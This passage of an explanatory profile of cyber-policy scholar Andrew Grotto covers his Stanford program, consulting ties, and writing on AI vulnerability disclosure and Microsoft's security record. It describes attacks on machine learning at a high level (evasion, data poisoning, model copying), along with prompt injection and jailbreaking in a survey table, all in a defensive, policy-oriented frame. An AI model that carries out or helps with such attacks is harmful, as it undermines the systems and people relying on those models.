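Most students are in their mid to late twenties and have worked for a few years, he said, and about 40 percent come from abroad. Some have served in the US military, some are diplomats for other governments, and others come from companies and may return to them. The class that started in autumn 2026 has 33 students from 19 countries and regions and is the program's largest so far, according to Morgan in *Masters in International Policy*. Its cyber students include Donna Lee, a former South Korean diplomat who wants to study how AI will affect her country's alliance with the United States, and Mariana Rozo Paz, a Colombian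 who began working on the impact of algorithms in law school. Of two cyber students who graduated in 2026, one was joining the policy team for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and the other was going to Nairobi to work on digital infrastructure.

Applicants don't need a technical background. The program accepts a first degree in any subject, provided they have some quantitative skills, and students who want more technical knowledge can take other courses at Stanford or online. Grotto recommends a Python course on Coursera and says he has tried some of the site's courses himself. He said the degree prepares people to handle policy problems and isn't meant to train chief information officers. This follows from his view of his White House job, where he thought the hardest work was managing people and finding common ground among departments that disagreed. In his experience, almost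 every cybersecurity problem is partly a human one. But he also told Infosec that some technical skills are necessary for certain work, and that forensics, for example, requires knowing how to hack.

The specialization will become "AI, Cyber, and Tech Policy" for students who enter in autumn 2027 or later, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Cyber Policy and Security*.

### Sagewood and the board posts

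Outside Stanford, Grotto is president and chief executive of Sagewood Global Strategies, which advises companies on technology policy and risk.

Some of Grotto's consulting clients are companies that want to be seen as leaders on cyber policy. He prepares their executives for high-level meetings such as the World Economic Forum in Davos. He also helps the companies answer the requests for information that agencies publish while considering a new regulation, which lets them try to influence the rules they will have to follow.

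The other kind of client knows that cyber threats or new regulations affect its business and wants help dealing with them. This often means explaining geopolitics. The week before the interview, Grotto was in Hong Kong talking to private equity clients about US-China relations and about AI regulation in China, the United States and Europe. He said he had never encountered such pessimism about the Chinese economy and had heard a lot of talk about moving money elsewhere.

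In 2023 Fortinet also listed him on the board of Slamfire, the company behind the video game developer Turtle Rock Studios, and on the advisory board of Cygnvs, which helps companies manage cyber incidents. Slamfire is a subsidiary of Tencent, the Chinese technology group, so Grotto sits on the board of a Chinese-owned company while directing a program that studies Chinese technology policy. A reader of the program's work on China would want to know this, though it doesn't show that either role has influenced the other.

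Grotto told Infosec that he is "very, very careful" to keep consulting and research separate and always makes clear "what hat I'm wearing", to comply with ethical and conflict-of-interest rules. He described a "firewall of sorts" that covers money and the way he credits and signs his work. It does not cover ideas, and he does not claim otherwise. His research informs the advice he gives clients, and his work for clients shapes what he teaches. He did not mention anyone at Stanford who checks the arrangement, though the question didn't come up.

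This makes disclosure more important, and his biographies vary in how much they disclose. Fortinet named both Sagewood and Tencent. In June 2026 CPO Magazine named Google Cloud as a company he advises and mentioned his seat on Slamfire's board, but did not name Slamfire's owner. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some of the companies he advises compete with Microsoft, which he often criticizes. His July 2026 Stanford profile mentions neither the firm nor the board posts.

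## Writing on AI and software security since 2017

Since leaving the White House, Grotto has written about how governments should treat AI and why the software federal agencies buy is so hard to secure. His work on software security has led him to criticize Microsoft repeatedly.

### Modified crops and AI

Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* compares AI with genetically modified crops. The abstract describes the crops without naming them, presumably so that readers could easily take them for AI. It describes a long-awaited technology that has reached the market after research funded by the US government and mostly American companies, and that promises longer lives, less poverty and better products. According to the abstract, most scientists and policymakers think the technology is safe, but some commentators warn that careless or malicious use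 could cause a planet-wide catastrophe.

Many Europeans rejected genetically modified crops despite the scientists' confidence, and Murphy and Levidow describe how protests led large food retailers to remove modified ingredients from their own-brand products. In 1999 EU politicians imposed an unofficial moratorium on new approvals. American regulators kept approving crops that nobody could sell in the EU, and in 2003 the United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. This history suggests that an argument about AI safety could also turn into one about trade, the field Grotto trained in.

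The comparison is weaker for consumers. Most of the benefit of modified ingredients went to farmers and seed companies, so retailers could drop them and shoppers would hardly notice. People who use AI to write or program benefit directly and would miss it at once. A worried public might still demand strict rules, but it would give up more than European shoppers did.

### Treating flaws in AI as security flaws

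In November 2021 Grotto published a working paper with James Dempsey, a lecturer at Berkeley's law school and senior policy adviser to Grotto's Stanford program. They were concerned with deliberate attacks on machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from data where older programs follow rules that a programmer wrote. Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, name four kinds of attack:

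- **Evasion.** The attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it, for example by putting marks on a road sign.
- **Data poisoning.** The attacker tampers with the training data, and the model learns something false.
- **Model replication.** The attacker copies a model, for instance by training another one on its answers.
- **Ordinary software flaws.** The attacker exploits a bug in the code around the model, as with any other program.

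*Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey, 2021) describes a team that fooled three image-recognition networks by changing one pixel per picture. Some attacks on AI work without access to the model or its training data, and an attack developed on one model may work on others. Yet Dempsey and Grotto thought too many organizations adopting AI were "oblivious" to the danger.

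Dempsey and Grotto's remedy was vulnerability disclosure, in which people who find a security flaw report it to those who can fix it. The practice was controversial at first, but by 2021 many companies had adopted it and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had made it compulsory for federal agencies. The two reasoned that AI models are software, so the same procedure should cover them. Disclosure would also show companies how their systems fail in real use.

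In comments to NIST with Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci, Grotto had already urged the government to treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks unless someone showed otherwise. He and Dempsey likewise wanted officials to assume that existing policies covered AI as software, but also, for the time being, to say so. Dempsey explains that people had long treated AI as outside existing rules, and many would not realize that a policy covered it unless the policy named it.

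Most of their proposals were small additions to work already under way. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could announce that its order on disclosure included AI. NIST could mention AI in its guidance on buying secure software, and the lists of components that suppliers give their customers could include AI models. They also said the White House budget office should enforce a December 2020 order from President Trump that required agencies to list their uses of AI and switch off any that were not secure and reliable.

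### One flaw report, from finder to fix

An invented case shows how far the procedure can be followed. A security researcher finds that a few faint pencil strokes make a bank's app read a $100 check as $700. She looks up the disclosure policy, in which the bank gives an address for reports, lists the tests it allows, and promises not to sue anyone who keeps to them. She sends photographs and instructions for reproducing the error. The bank's security team reproduces it, estimates how much a thief could steal, and passes the report to the company that built the model.

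The model misreads the check because of what it learned from its training data, not because any line of code is wrong. That knowledge is spread over a huge number of numerical settings, and nobody can simply pick out the bad ones and change them. If the fault lay in ordinary code, a programmer would find and correct the faulty lines, test the result and send out a patch, and the researcher could then publish her finding.

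The company can produce thousands of marked checks, add them to the training data and retrain the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons why this may not work well. Retraining can be expensive, and it can make a model worse at its normal job, in this case reading unmarked checks. A fix for one version may also fail on another, so any bank that had adapted the model to its own customers might need a separate fix. A different pattern of strokes might still fool the retrained model.

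The bank will probably keep the app running and limit the damage. It can compare the figure on each check with the amount written in words, or have a clerk look at every check over $500. These checks reduce what a thief can do with the flaw but don't remove it. The report was useful even without a patch, because the bank would not otherwise have known what to look for.

The bank could also have refused the report at the start by denying that the problem was a security flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make it harder for a facial recognition system to identify the wearer. People wear them for ordinary reasons, so it is hard to say where normal behavior ends and an attack begins.

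### What the 2022 workshop concluded

Musser and colleagues reported on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held with Grotto's program in July 2022. Academics, lawyers, government officials and company security staff attended. Dempsey helped organize the workshop and write the report. Grotto is not an author, so the report's conclusions are better evidence of his program's work than of his own opinions.

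The participants largely agreed with the 2021 paper. They thought that existing procedures for reporting, numbering and scoring software flaws were broad enough to cover many AI flaws, and that the differences between the two did not justify a separate system. But they expected those differences to change how companies respond, more often by reducing a risk than by removing it. They also warned against assigning AI flaws to existing security teams without extra training.

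The participants were less sure how serious the threat was. Most known attacks had come from research laboratories, though there was some evidence of real hackers exploiting such flaws. Companies that saw an attack rarely told anyone, partly because they had no trusted place to share the information. Grotto had worked on the same problem in 2012, when he negotiated the information-sharing title of the Senate's cybersecurity bill. This time the participants recommended voluntary arrangements, which could be as simple as regular meetings.

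The main federal anti-hacking statute often depends on "unauthorized access", which someone who fools a model with a doctored image may not need. The workshop's report still advised against new criminal laws, because other statutes probably cover malicious attacks already and a broad new offense could catch legitimate researchers. It recommended that agencies explain how their existing powers apply to AI security. It also called for more public funding for research, because by some counts less than 1 percent of academic work on AI dealt with attacks of this kind.

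### How many AI vendors accept reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), three researchers at the University of Edinburgh, later looked for disclosure policies from 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI in them. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, they searched the companies' websites, the main bug-reporting platforms and the web. They found no channel for reports at 96 of the companies (36 percent), and only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

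Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. Forty-six explained which AI reports they wanted, 115 had a policy that did not mention AI, and 103 either had no reporting channel (96) or rejected AI reports (7). The 115 policies that did not mention AI had the problem Dempsey and Grotto had expected. A researcher who finds a flaw in one of these companies' models cannot tell from the policy whether the company wants to hear about it.

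The policies that did address AI were more welcoming to some problems than others:

| Problem | Meaning | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Copying a model or its settings | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | Altered inputs that cause mistakes | 80% |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions that redirect a model | 71% |
| Harmful output | Dangerous or offensive answers | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | Talking a model out of its safety rules | 27% |
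| Hallucination | Made-up answers | 17% |

The companies' policies cover evasion and replication, two of the four attacks in the 2021 paper, relatively well. But most public incidents involving these companies concerned unsafe content, which many of the policies leave out. The study measures what companies publish, so it cannot show whether those with good policies fix more flaws.

### The argument about Microsoft

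On 1 February 2022 Microsoft offered federal agencies a discount on tools for managing logs, the records of who signed in to a system and what they opened. Investigators need logs to work out how intruders got in and whether they are still there. The White House budget office had told agencies in August 2021 to keep better logs, after the Russian espionage campaign commonly called SolarWinds.

In that campaign, Russian government hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring product made by SolarWinds. *What to Make of Microsoft's Year in Cybersecurity* (Grotto, 2022) calls the popular name misleading. About a third of the victims did not use Orion. However they got in, the hackers often spread further by exploiting known loopholes in how customers had configured Microsoft 365, Microsoft's cloud office software. Yet SolarWinds' share price fell by more than 40 percent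 over the following year, while Microsoft's rose by more than 40 percent.

Grotto attributes much of the difference to lock-in, a dependence on a supplier that makes switching too expensive or difficult. A SolarWinds customer could turn Orion off and then decide whether to stay with the company or cancel. An agency that runs on Windows and Office would have to buy replacements, retrain its staff and endure disruption. Because colleagues need to work together, they often have to switch as a group or not at all. He thinks lock-in lets a supplier pass more of the risk to its customers. It also rewards companies for releasing attractive products early and securing them later, a habit the industry calls "ship Monday, patch Tuesday".

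The figure most often cited for this argument is Microsoft's 85 percent share of office productivity software in federal agencies. Grotto took it from a study that the consultancy Omdia prepared for a trade association and for Google, which competes with Microsoft, and he told his readers so. A large share doesn't prove lock-in. When Omdia surveyed public-sector technology officials, their top reason for choosing a supplier of communication software was less work for their IT departments. Grotto accepts that this is a real benefit but adds that it makes agencies slow to change, even after an incident has exposed the risks.

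Logging is his main example of how a supplier can use this power. In written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), Microsoft described two levels of logging for federal customers. The basic level covered more than 400 kinds of events and kept the records for 90 days. Even after the Russian campaign, Microsoft at first planned to charge agencies for better logs. When lawmakers complained, it offered the better logs free for a year, and the discount followed. Grotto told Nextgov's *Security Specialists* (2022) that agencies would "get hammered" for refusing free security and could hardly cancel it once the free year ended.

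He also objected on technical grounds that if Microsoft's security tools share flaws with the Microsoft software they protect, a single attack could defeat both. This extends a 2003 argument by the security experts Bruce Schneier and Dan Geer, who compared relying on one company's software to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

Grotto didn't put all the blame on Microsoft. He found it "baffling" that the government would go without adequate logs, and wrote that nobody should question the commitment of Microsoft's security staff. He also reported that attackers exploited 58 previously unknown flaws across the industry in 2021, including 21 in Microsoft products, more than in any other company's. That count is weak evidence of carelessness, since attackers have the most to gain from software that nearly everyone uses.

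### Microsoft's reply and Grotto's interests

Microsoft's *Addressing Audit Log Storage for U.S. Federal Government Customers* says that logs do not prevent attacks but help in examining them afterward. The company told Nextgov that its new offer worked with more than 300 data sources, including other companies' products. It had also said that the Russian hackers forged identities only after getting into customers' accounts by other means, partly through weak passwords. It declined to comment on the monoculture argument.

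An agency without good logs cannot be sure that an intruder has gone, and this objection prevailed, though Microsoft is right that logs do not stop intruders. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts at the State Department and elsewhere, and logs were important in detecting them. Microsoft then agreed to provide such logs by default, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, welcomed the change and called charging extra for necessary logs a "recipe for inadequate visibility".

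The outcome supports Grotto's view that logging should be a standard feature. It also suggests that locked-in customers have some bargaining power, because the government got better terms without leaving Microsoft, though only after a second serious breach.

Grotto has a financial interest in this argument because he advises competitors of Microsoft, including Google Cloud, as his Infosecurity Magazine and CPO Magazine biographies disclose. Google sells an alternative to Microsoft's office software and would gain if agencies switched. The biography printed with his 2022 article doesn't mention consulting, though he may not have had these clients then. His evidence about the logs is easy to check and doesn't depend on his clients, so the interest matters more for what he emphasizes. Another supplier with 85 percent of the market would create the same risk, so the monoculture argument supports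 using several suppliers rather than switching to a particular rival.

### Who should pay for insecure software

Near the end of the 2022 article, Grotto asks whether some security features should be standard, so that a supplier who leaves them out faces a backlash from customers or regulators. He doesn't say what the regulators should do. One possibility is software liability, which would make companies legally responsible for major failures caused by flawed code. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and outside experts, recommended it to Congress. According to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*, the government had carried out almost all of the proposals, and this one was the glaring exception.

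President Biden also called for software liability in 2023. After Trump returned to office, Dempsey argued in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (2025) that more secure software would serve the new administration's goals of national security, efficiency and innovation. Dempsey's earlier work with Grotto does not show that Grotto shares this view.

Musser and colleagues explain that customers rarely get a clear ruling under existing law, because suppliers disclaim responsibility in their contracts and courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. A new law would have to define which flaws a careful company should have avoided. That would be hardest for machine learning, where even a careful company may be unable to remove a known flaw.

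### Federal IT, Congress and flaws found by AI

Grotto (2025), in *How can DOGE fix federal IT?*, addressed the argument about lock-in to Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which was then looking for savings across the government, and urged it to "lock out vendor lock-in". He wrote that, by various estimates, the government pays two to four times as much for IT as private companies do. He added that it gets worse service and has trouble defending its systems, partly because suppliers charge extra for protection against flaws in their own products.

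In the same article, published by Federal News Network, he wrote that he had "contributed to" Obama's 2016 cybersecurity plan and Trump's 2017 order, a more modest description than Stanford's "principal architect". He thought both had made only limited progress on the problem. The 2017 order's preference for shared services may even have made it worse, since sharing can leave more agencies dependent on the same supplier.

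In January 2026, news broke that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign, had compromised email systems used by House staff, including staff of the committees on China, intelligence, foreign affairs and the armed services. That year, in Federal News Network's *When Congress gets hacked*, Grotto argued that Congress, besides being a victim, has a duty to make sure that cyber laws and budgets are adequate and to be open about its own security problems. The information-sharing law is a good example of what he wants Congress to attend to, since lawmakers have kept it in force with short extensions.

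Grotto has most recently written about AI that finds flaws in software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies early access to its model Claude Mythos (Nolan, 2026). The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to strengthen important systems before attackers had similar tools. In "Who Will Break Who: Microsoft or Mythos?", published in CPO Magazine on 5 June, Grotto asked what such a model means for systems that have "routinely proven to be insecure", using Microsoft as his example.

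Microsoft's own engineers had the same worry. ProPublica obtained details of an internal meeting in mid-May at which a manager said Mythos was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In April it had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, which businesses and governments use to manage documents. The engineers treated 31 May as the date the rest of the world would catch up. On 14 July Microsoft released patches for more than 600 flaws, a record at the time.

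Microsoft was fixing the most dangerous flaws first, which is normal practice. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, told ProPublica that this may no longer be safe, because an AI system can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Microsoft replied that it had long accounted for such combinations and was using AI to sort and fix flaws faster.

These numbers support Grotto's complaint that Microsoft's products contain many unfixed flaws, and lock-in makes the delay in fixing them worse for agencies that cannot quickly move their documents elsewhere. They don't show that Microsoft's code is worse than its competitors'. Other software companies face the same flood of reports, as do the volunteers who maintain much of the free software the internet runs on.
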